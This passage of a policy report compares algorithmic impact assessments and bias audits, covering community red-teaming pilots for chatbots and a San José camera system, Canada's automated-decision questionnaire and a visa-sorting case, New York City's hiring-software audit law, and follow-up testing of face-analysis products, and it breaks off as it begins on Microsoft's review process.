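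Participants also found faults in the software. Zuzi told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location. It struggled with local slang and with differences between regions' legal systems, and it sometimes repeated itself. Participants did like some things about it, and compared its tone to that of an older sister who knows the law. But some doubted that a chatbot was the right tool at all, and Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start with that question.

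The second chatbot, Zenith, offered tarot readings, astrology and relationship advice. Its maker, a company owned by a private-equity firm, also sells consultations with psychics. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes online workshops that combined an impact assessment with red-teaming, in which 28 undergraduates in San Francisco tested Zenith's personas. The students worried about emotional dependence, what would happen to their private conversations, and weak safeguards for someone who disclosed self-harm or abuse. Yet they were often more comfortable confiding in the chatbot than in a stranger, which makes the privacy risk more serious.

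The third pilot was in San José, California, where the city was training software on images from cameras it had mounted on a vehicle. The software looked for potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes, but also for tents and for vehicles people were living in. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the system to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Some also questioned whether the city was doing enough about the high rents that had contributed to homelessness.

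It is hard to tell how many of these concerns were new to the developers. The partners in the Zuzi pilot already knew that the chatbot might give false information, and San José's privacy office had expected objections to the cameras. Zuzi's contradictory messages about privacy were clearly a fault that nobody had fixed. But neither chatbot report includes a list of risks the developers had written down in advance, which would have let the lab count what each workshop added.

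The pilots also missed some of the people the systems could affect. The Zuzi workshops were in English and included no children, although many scenarios were about children in crisis, and rural survivors were underrepresented. Zenith's testers were mostly media-studies students, and the lab did not consult the psychics whose work the chatbot might replace. In San José, the lab heard mainly from people who worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represent homeless people.

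### What the organisations did

Kwanele mainly wanted feedback that would improve the chatbot's performance. It committed to modest changes, such as clearer formatting and more accurate definitions of abuse and consent. It also discussed collecting less location data and adding a way for users to give feedback, but it made no formal changes during the assessment. Data & Society attribute this partly to limited time and resources, but also suggest the developers may have been unprepared for deeper questions about using a chatbot for this purpose.

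Zenith's maker treated the workshops as free user testing. Although the students had worried about dependence, the company continued to plan features that would keep people using the chatbot, such as new personas that they could unlock over time. The product manager wrote that many common-sense protections had been "brushed aside under the unrelenting objective of imminent return-on-investment". The manager valued the assessment as written evidence to use in arguments inside the company, but Data & Society give no example of a decision that it changed.

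While the assessment was under way, The Guardian reported on its front page that San José was training AI to detect tents and lived-in vehicles. The article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, and the public reacted fiercely. In response to the article, city staff said they would reassess the pilot. According to Young and Kneese, the city then moved its focus from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety.

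How far it moved is unclear. A City of San José press release from September 2025, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still described the system as trained to spot lived-in vehicles, along with potholes, parking violations and illegal dumping. Dorsey's *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions sees positive results* (2025), a local television report from the same day, also mentioned lived-in vehicles. The press release may have been describing the pilot as it began in 2023. When the city later released results from a second phase, the news site StateScoop gave potholes, dumping and debris as examples of what the system detects, which doesn't rule out lived-in vehicles. The 97% in the press release is the accuracy for potholes and doesn't measure how the system affects people who live in vehicles.

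Young and Kneese conclude that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to a community's documented concerns. In its summary of the three pilots, Data & Society warns that assessments can become merely symbolic without outside pressure or a commitment to act.

The pilots only weakly support the point about backlash. Of the three organisations, only San José faced a front-page story, and only San José was reported to have changed its project's goals. But a city council also answers to voters, and Kwanele had fewer resources to make changes. The article also appeared before the assessment was finished, so nobody can know how the city would have responded to the assessment alone. The assessment may have influenced the new plan, because residents had named road safety as a priority. The accounts of the pilots don't describe a legal threat against any of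 the three organisations, so the part of the conclusion about legal liability needs other evidence.

Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, publish early findings and work with journalists. They recognise that working with journalists could lose assessors their access, since an organisation has little reason to let in people who may brief the press. However, officials in San José told the lab that a public assessment could have addressed some of the article's concerns before it was published.

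The lab was often in a weak position. *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, Data & Society's undated account of the lab's early projects, describes a product that changed drastically 20 minutes before the first workshop and partners who lost their jobs partway through. The researchers worried that their presence might lend approval to harmful systems, but some partners told them that their presence allowed staff to refuse a project or slow it down. The account doesn't identify those projects, so readers can't check what became of them.

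### Templates and workshops compared

Templates take much less work than community-led assessments, as an intern can fill one in alone in an afternoon. The early community-led projects often took many months. In May 2026 the lab and the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, published a guide to the lab's method. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) recommends two 90-minute sessions with each community group, and lists interpreters, childcare, snacks and gift cards among the things an agency will need.

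For that money, an organisation hears from people who know things that its engineers probably don't. A general template might well include a question about privacy, but probably not one about whether a violent partner could read the conversation. Once survivors have raised that risk, a template for similar chatbots could include it. If the classroom trial's finding that people notice the harms covered by a form's questions is correct, workshops could be a good source of questions. The questions would have to be specific to a type of product, because concerns about Zuzi are of little use to someone assessing a pothole detector.

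Researchers have also tested the two methods differently. They have judged templates by whether users like them, find them complete or list new harms when using them, and workshops by whether participants raise concerns that a technical audit would miss. No trial has had one group assess a system with a template and another assess the same system in a workshop, so it isn't known which method would find more of the serious problems.

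None of these trials measured harm. Data & Society acknowledge that their process does not quantify the changes a system introduces. In San José, the relevant figures would include how many people living in vehicles were fined or towed, and how many got help with housing, before and after the city changed its plans. For Zuzi, they would include how many survivors obtained protection orders and how many had an abuser discover their conversations, though data on those discoveries would be very difficult to collect safely.

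Comparing cities may be more practical. Data & Society claims on its *Our Impact* page to have helped make AI materials available to more than 900 cities, agencies and other public bodies through the GovAI Coalition. That number doesn't show how many used the materials, but even if only a few dozen agencies tried the toolkit, researchers could compare them with similar agencies that were buying the same kind of system without it. They could count how many purchases each group cancelled or changed, and how many residents later complained or appealed.

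## Canada's compulsory assessment for government decision systems

Canadian federal departments must complete a standard questionnaire before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people or businesses, such as who gets a visa or a benefit. The government publishes the questions and the departments' answers, so anyone can compare the answers with what applicants say about the system. Companies rarely publish their impact assessments, so outsiders have to rely on whatever summaries the companies release.

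The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the federal government, requires the assessment in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. Unlike New York City's law on hiring software, it does not bind private companies. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system can fall under the directive even if an officer makes the final decision.

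The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the system is still easy to change, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. Departments publish the second version. They should then update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change.

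### How the score works

As of May 2026, the questionnaire had 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Of the risk points, 55 come from questions about the system's data and 52 from questions about possible effects on people's rights, health, finances and environment. The remaining risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

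A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its risk score. It then divides the score, reduced or not, by 169, and the resulting percentage determines which of four impact levels the system falls into.

Take a system with 90 risk points:

- With 61 mitigation points, it scores 90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is Level III (high impact).
- With 62 mitigation points, it scores (90 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 45%, which is Level II (moderate impact).

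The 62nd mitigation point can therefore lower a system by a whole level, while the first 61 make no difference to the score. Any system with 86 to 99 risk points can drop from Level III to Level II this way. An official whose project has 61 mitigation points has a strong reason to find one more. That point might come from a better appeals process or from a written procedure that nobody follows.

The department could even earn the deduction without consulting anyone about the system's effects, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the other 67 are enough. But the directive separately requires departments to consult their own lawyers.

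The weights also limit how much a system's possible effects on people can raise its level. If a department gave the worst possible answer to all 20 questions about impact, those answers alone would produce a score of 31%, or Level II. Such a system would probably collect more points elsewhere, for instance for using sensitive personal information. Still, the level also depends heavily on how a department builds a system and what data it uses.

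The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means that unknown risks are scored as low. If officials couldn't answer questions that should have contributed 10 of the 90 risk points in the example, the system would score 80 ÷ 169 = 47% and fall to Level II without any mitigation.

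Spotify's teams often knew little about systems they had inherited, and a department may also know little about software it buys from a supplier. The second assessment should fill some of these gaps, because by then the system exists and officials can examine it.

### What each level requires

The table lists some of the main duties in the April 2023 version of the directive. The government amended it in June 2025, so details may have changed.

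| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Can be automatic | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Can be automatic | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | Made by a person | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | Made by a person | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion | Treasury Board |

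At every level, a department must test for bias before launch, monitor the results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. In the example, dropping to Level II would spare the department the training courses, the rule that a person makes the final decision, and the approval of its deputy head (its most senior civil servant).

Only Level IV systems clearly have a forum outside the department of the kind Watkins and colleagues recommend, because the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve them. The directive also falls short of the AI Now proposal because it lets people challenge a decision that affects them but has no procedure for challenging the assessment itself.

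Expert review provides a weaker check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) says reviewers should first compare the department's answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, reviewers should pause until the department has dealt with the problem. This is a sensible protection against a score that is too low, but Level I systems need no review, so a system wrongly scored as Level I may never reach a reviewer.

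The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide recommends choosing people from outside the department and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. The department may publish a summary instead of the full review, and it can reject the recommendations.

### Sorting visa applications

One published assessment covers a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which many visitors to Canada need. The system began as two pilot projects in 2018, and the immigration department later made them permanent, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* (2024).

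The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity. It can automatically find a routine applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers must still check whether anything else, such as a criminal record, bars the applicant from Canada, and they make the final decision. The department does not show officers the system's rules or analysis, so that neither influences their decisions. An officer who receives only complex cases might guess how the system sorted them.

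The department assessed the system at Level II. It rated the effect on individuals' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows the law.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examined the assessment and the expert review that accompanied it. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer. The department described its bias tests, audit trails and records of when officers overrode the system, but said that many of the underlying documents were not public. Outsiders can therefore read that the department has a process for testing bias, but often cannot check what the tests found.

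The National Research Council, which is independent of the immigration department but still part of the federal government, carried out the expert review. Its reviewers mainly examined how the department had built the model and paid less attention to how officers made decisions.

The model is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow from start to finish. The reviewers praised its transparency. They also discussed how the department dealt with the small share of refusals in its data. If one in ten past applications had been refused, a model that approved everybody would be right 90% of the time without having learned anything. Developers can reduce this problem by removing some approved applications from the training data.

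The reviewers recommended experiments with more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. That may well have been the better choice for applicants, and outsiders can see the reason for it in the published documents. But in this case the department defended its design rather than changing it.

### What applicants said

To compare these documents with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. The earliest post dated from June 2021, and the collection ended in September 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts into 42 topics, then closely read those in the three topics specifically about temporary resident visas.

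Applicants often didn't understand how the department judged them, and tried to work it out from one another's cases. One said that a friend had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, but the department refused him a transit visa, citing insufficient finances. Others wondered whether a US visa would speed up an application, or how much money to show in their bank account. One person wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

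Das and colleagues concluded that the department had made the system easier for officials to inspect but had not made decisions clearer to applicants. They also thought the assessment covered nationality and wealth in too little detail and neglected the burden of waiting.

This is evidence of what some applicants worried about, but not of how common the worries were. People whose applications went badly have more reason to post, and the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts. The three relevant topics made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts. Das and colleagues do not present the posts as representative of public opinion.

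The posts also can't show what the sorting system caused. An officer must have refused the man in transit, because the system cannot refuse anyone. Staff shortages or a rise in applications could have caused the long waits. Officers also use Chinook, a separate Excel-based tool that summarises applications. Immigration lawyers have criticised it in connection with generic refusals, though the department says Chinook makes no decisions. A complaint about a vague refusal letter might therefore be about Chinook or about an officer who was rushing.

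Das and colleagues argue that the sorting system mostly benefits applicants with simple cases, because it speeds up applications that were already easy. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Officers could use the time saved on easy cases for difficult ones, which might shorten everyone's wait. The department could check this by comparing waits for complex applications before and after it introduced the system. If the 2018 pilots covered only some visa offices, it could also compare those offices with the others.

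### Impacts on the form and harms to people

The posts are better evidence about the questionnaire than about the visa system. Level II decisions are supposed to have effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term. A visa refusal can have a lasting effect, even though it seems to fit this description because the applicant can apply again. One pregnant Reddit user, whose parents' first application had failed, wanted them there for the birth in November. The parents would miss the birth even if a visa granted in December formally reversed the refusal.

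*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes recorded impacts from actual harms, as Watkins and colleagues do. It attributes the gap to institutions defining impacts as things they can measure and manage. In the visa case, the rating for rights and freedoms may be correct under the official definition, since a foreign visitor generally has no right to a visa, but it still leaves out most of what the applicants were worried about.

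Officials have responded to such criticism by repeatedly revising the questionnaire. They review the directive every two years. In 2023 they added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. In June 2025 they added more detailed questions about systems and their effects, and gave departments more space to explain their answers. The questionnaire now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in late 2024.

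Officials can revise the assessment to fix an omission, but they first need some way to learn of it. For example, they could cover the missed birth by adding a question about whether a delay could cause a loss that later approval would not undo. For the third review, they consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, civil-society organisations and other governments, but the Government of Canada's summary doesn't mention any sessions with visa or benefit applicants. Workshops like those for the Zuzi chatbot would be one way to hear from applicants.

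Adding questions won't help much if the scoring gives the answers little weight. It also makes assessments harder to compare, because a department's score may change when the questionnaire does, even if the system stays the same.

### How many systems departments have assessed

Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, spent two years building a database of automated tools from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it contained 303 tools, 95% of them in federal agencies. The official collection of impact assessments had 18 entries, CTV News reported. A government spokesperson said the directive concerns systems with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and that many uses of AI have no such impact. Software that spots marine mammals in aerial photographs, for example, doesn't need an assessment.

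The 18 assessments were equivalent to about 6% of the tools in Redden's database, but this is not a compliance rate. To calculate one, an outsider would need to know how many of the tools fell under the directive.

In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, with over 400 entries from 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Officials assembled this early version from existing sources, including the impact assessments themselves, and planned to consult the public in 2026 on improvements. The announcement gave no new total for impact assessments.

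A separate study, *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), analysed all 409 systems on the register. About 39%, or roughly 160 systems, were in production, and 44% were still in development. The 2023 version of the directive applied only to systems in production.

About 86% of the systems were for government employees, but this does not necessarily exempt them, because a tool for employees can still help them make decisions about other people. One system on the register highlights details for officers who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers. Another, at the border agency, searches 28 banks of personal information and ranks possible matches to help flag high-risk travellers and goods. Either could need an assessment, depending on when the department acquired it and how officers use it.

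Das and colleagues found that few systems on the register had completed assessments, and took this as a sign that departments' practice differed from the rules. They may be right, but they did not work out how many systems needed an assessment. If a tenth of the 160 systems in production supported decisions about people or businesses, departments would need about 16 assessments, and the 18 that existed in 2024 would be enough. If a quarter did, departments would need 40, more than twice as many as existed.

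Readers could easily answer this question from the register if each entry recorded whether the directive applied, the system's impact level, and where to find the assessment. Das and colleagues describe fields including a system's purpose, users, supplier and data, but none for these three items. They also found no entry for Chinook, though it might appear under another name.

### Compliance, changes and outcomes

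Officials have known about some of the scheme's weaknesses for years. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed periodic review, expert review and the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges.

One goal of the next official review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. Officials proposed that a senior manager in each department approve its assessments and sign a report confirming that the department followed the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of these reports. The review did not report how many departments were complying at the time.

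At least part of the proposal seems to have been adopted. The current instructions mention approval of assessments and a second reporting requirement, neither of which was in the 2023 text. The government's account of the 2025 amendments also mentions stronger accountability for senior officials, but not an annual summary. Signed reports would make it riskier for a manager to ignore the directive, but they would still be first-party evidence. An independent audit of a random sample of systems would be more convincing.

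It is also unclear whether an assessment has ever changed or stopped a system. The government's progress report and the two studies by Das and colleagues describe no such case. Departments have abandoned projects for other reasons. For example, the Public Health Agency of Canada ended one that searched social media for warning signs of suicide, and gave cost and "methodologies" as factors, according to CTV News.

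Outsiders may not see some changes between a department's first and second assessments. A department might learn from the first that a planned system would reach Level III, redesign it, and then publish only the second, which puts it at Level II. That could be the scheme working as intended, or it could mean that officials had found one more mitigation point or answered "unknown" more often. If departments published both versions, anyone could compare the answers. This would take almost no extra work, because departments already have to complete the questionnaire twice.

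The duty most relevant to outcomes is to publish information on how effective and efficient each system is. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page on the government's wiki, still listed guidance on how to do so as upcoming in late 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Even a full report would measure success against the programme's own objectives. The visa system, for example, could meet a target for average processing time while applicants with complicated cases waited longer than before.

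## New York City's hiring law and the effect of publishing results

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. The audit is much narrower than an impact assessment. The auditor compares how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races, and the law does not require anyone to consider whether the employer should use the software at all. But the law covers private companies, which Canada's directive does not, so it shows how firms respond when an audit is compulsory and public.

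The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

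The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67.

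Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. The difference between 30% and 20% is one person if ten men and ten women applied, but if 10,000 of each applied, it is a thousand people and almost certainly not due to chance. City rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some meaningless ratios but often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

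When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, as many do, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the invented shop chain, which telephones only the top-scoring fifth. If 500 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the top 400 are 250 men and 150 women, women are called at 0.6 times the rate of men. The audit would also miss the chatbot's lower scores for applicants over fifty, because the law doesn't require employers to check for age or disability bias.

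An auditor may also pool data from different jobs and employers. A tool might advance 40 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and do the reverse for finance jobs. Both groups would then have a pooled rate of 30%, giving a ratio of 1, even though the less favoured group's ratio is 0.5 in each type of job.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford University study of 4 million applications that a single vendor's software had screened for about 1,700 positions. The overall averages hid disparities that appeared when the researchers examined each position separately. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool's treatment of their group failed the four-fifths rule.

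The law also does not cover the people who work with the tool. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona's public employment agency, including the staff who chose search terms and drew up shortlists. Men and women did about equally well overall, but women had an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. An auditor who checked only the search software could not have determined how much of that gap came from staff decisions.

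### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers checked. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

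These numbers look like mass disobedience, but a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. The employer might:

- not use such a tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- be waiting for an auditor;
- have an audit but be withholding the results;
- have sent the notice to applicants by email or post;
- have put the documents where the students couldn't find them.

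Some of these would break the law and some would not, and an outsider usually can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". As with the Canadian assessments, the 5% of employers with an audit is therefore not a compliance rate. The sample also consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

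Of the 26 employers that responded to the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

Employers also have a financial reason to withhold bad results. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

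The published results were much better than that. Wright and colleagues counted only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. Selective publication could easily produce such a difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 get bad results. If 30 of the 40 with good results publish them, but only five of the 60 with bad results do, 86% of the published audits will look good, compared with 40% of all audits. The researchers couldn't show that this had happened. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before their study began, but it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

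### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for much longer and had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

About half of the audits can include a warning sign even though only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, because a single audit can report many ratios. A full audit can report 23: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance (9 ÷ 386) of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one that did (1 − 0.977²³).

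Even the acceptable ratios were doubtful, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for women is 30 ÷ 150 = 20%, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.67.

Gerchick and colleagues repeated this worst-case calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

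The law allows audits to use invented test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores are, on average, the same for every group, so such an audit will tend to make any tool look fair.

Auditors have a lot of freedom even with real data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an auditor may exclude particular periods from the data as long as the audit discloses it. The rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

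The audits can't show whether discrimination fell. Of the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of those successors reused data from the same period as the 2023 report, and it was often unclear whether the tool had changed. Several organisations had posted the new audit at the old web address, so the earlier one was no longer available to anyone who hadn't saved it.

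### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

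The department had found one problem in its review of the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these included doubts about the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and wrote about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

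Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made lists of employers with published audits, and the department took the 32 companies from those lists. It therefore overlooked employers that had published nothing, so an employer that wanted to avoid attention would have done better not to post an audit.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to research why it received so few complaints. It cited limited resources and said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance.

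That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the department would probably receive few complaints even if most employers were ignoring the law. Applicants rarely know whether software rejected them or how much weight the employer gave its score, so they have little basis for a complaint.

Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became the department's commissioner early in the year, and the mayor gave him more money and staff. The new research and analytics division should make complex investigations easier, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), in which the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.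 It is not yet clear how much of this effort has gone into Local Law 144.

### Naming companies that sold biased face analysis

Publishing results seems to have worked better in an older case. In 2018, the study *Gender Shades* tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii as companies whose products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

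*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) later tested the three companies' updated products on the same photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three had narrowed the gaps between groups, and their overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points.

The researchers also tested software from two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's software was wrong on 8.66% of all photographs and 31.37% of those of darker-skinned women. For Kairos, a smaller company, the figures were 6.60% and 22.50%. By then, the three named companies' software was clearly more accurate than either.

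This is good evidence that the products changed, because outsiders measured the same products before and after. It is weaker evidence that the publicity caused the change, because face analysis was improving quickly at the time and the named companies might have updated their products anyway. The poor results at Amazon and Kairos suggest that general progress had not fixed the problem everywhere. But *Gender Shades* had not tested those two companies, so nobody can tell whether they had improved just as much from a worse starting point.

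The comparison also covered only five companies. If being named made no difference, the three named companies would still have the three lowest error rates one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five. *Gender Shades* also did not choose its companies at random. Large firms with strong research teams may have been both more likely to be tested and better able to fix their software.

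The named companies also knew what kind of test they had done poorly on, so they might have improved their products more on posed portraits of politicians than on blurry security camera images. Testing the products on a different kind of photograph would have helped to check this. Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because harm depends on who uses the software and for what, which the study didn't measure.

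Still, publicity had several advantages here that it lacks under Local Law 144. The researchers chose the test and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. They tested every product on the same photographs, so customers could compare the products. The companies had also built the software, so they could retrain it. The New York law applies to employers, which mostly rent their tools from vendors. An employer with a bad result may be able to do little except complain to the vendor or stop using the tool.

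### Whether firms will cooperate

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, predicted some of these difficulties. He argues that much of the knowledge needed to assess a system is available only to the people who build it, so a regulator must give them considerable discretion and rely on their cooperation. But companies also want to make money and avoid liability. This gives them reasons to define harms narrowly and avoid recording anything a plaintiff could use, so their compliance is likely to be symbolic.

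The evidence on Local Law 144 supports the part about discretion. Employers decide whether their tools are covered, and nearly all of those that answered the survey had decided theirs were not. The audit based on random numbers is a very clear case of symbolic compliance. So is a vendor's statement, quoted by Gerchick and colleagues, that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

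But an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law, not complying symbolically, if the law covers its tool. A regulator with more staff and a willingness to investigate could act against it. Weak enforcement may therefore explain as much of New York's experience as the companies' control over information does.

Even willing employers can also lack knowledge of how their hiring tools work. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. In Barcelona, the employment agency could not find out how its supplier's search tool matched and ranked candidates.

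In the face-analysis case, anyone could send photographs to the companies' services, so the researchers could find the errors without the companies' cooperation, although they needed the companies to fix them. Outsiders would find it harder to test a hiring tool this way. They would have to submit many fictitious applications, and they couldn't tell from a rejection whether the software or a recruiter was responsible.

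Selbst nevertheless thinks compulsory assessments can do some good. In his account, one aim is to make companies consider harms early enough to prevent them, and the other is to create a record of what they decided and why. Companies' incentives make the first aim difficult, but the second can succeed even if many companies comply poorly, because regulators can learn from an incomplete set of records and write better rules. He also thinks assessments could gradually become part of how engineers work, so companies would need less forcing. To help with this, he recommends timing the requirements to match natural pauses in product development, when a team can most easily hand over information.

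The evidence from New York supports his point about records fairly well. From only 44 reports, Gerchick and colleagues identified missing data, unrealistic tests and confusing formats, and proposed ten improvements for future laws. They recommend, for example, that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep the old versions available. The same reports are a poor guide to how biased hiring tools are in general, because the employers with the worst results had the most reason not to publish.

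There is less support for the idea that attitudes will change. If companies were getting used to the audits, most of the 2023 reports should have been followed by another, but only about half were, though the researchers may have missed some. The three companies named in *Gender Shades* did improve their products, but they did so after public criticism, which doesn't show that companies will adopt assessments as routine. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York because of the law, although it still used them elsewhere. Whether this made hiring fairer depends on how biased that employer's recruiters are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

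## How Microsoft uses both practices

Microsoft combines impact assessment and red-teaming in a single review process. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published in September, sets out the current rules, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) mainly covers the 2024 process.

Browse with Copilot, a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser, shows how the process works. A user asks for something, such as a restaurant booking, and an AI model does it by clicking through web pages and filling in forms.

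### Assessing a product before release

A product team first answers a few factual questions about what it is building, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. As with Canada's questionnaire, a wrong answer could lead to a lighter review. Microsoft has added quality checks but does not report how many wrong answers they have caught.

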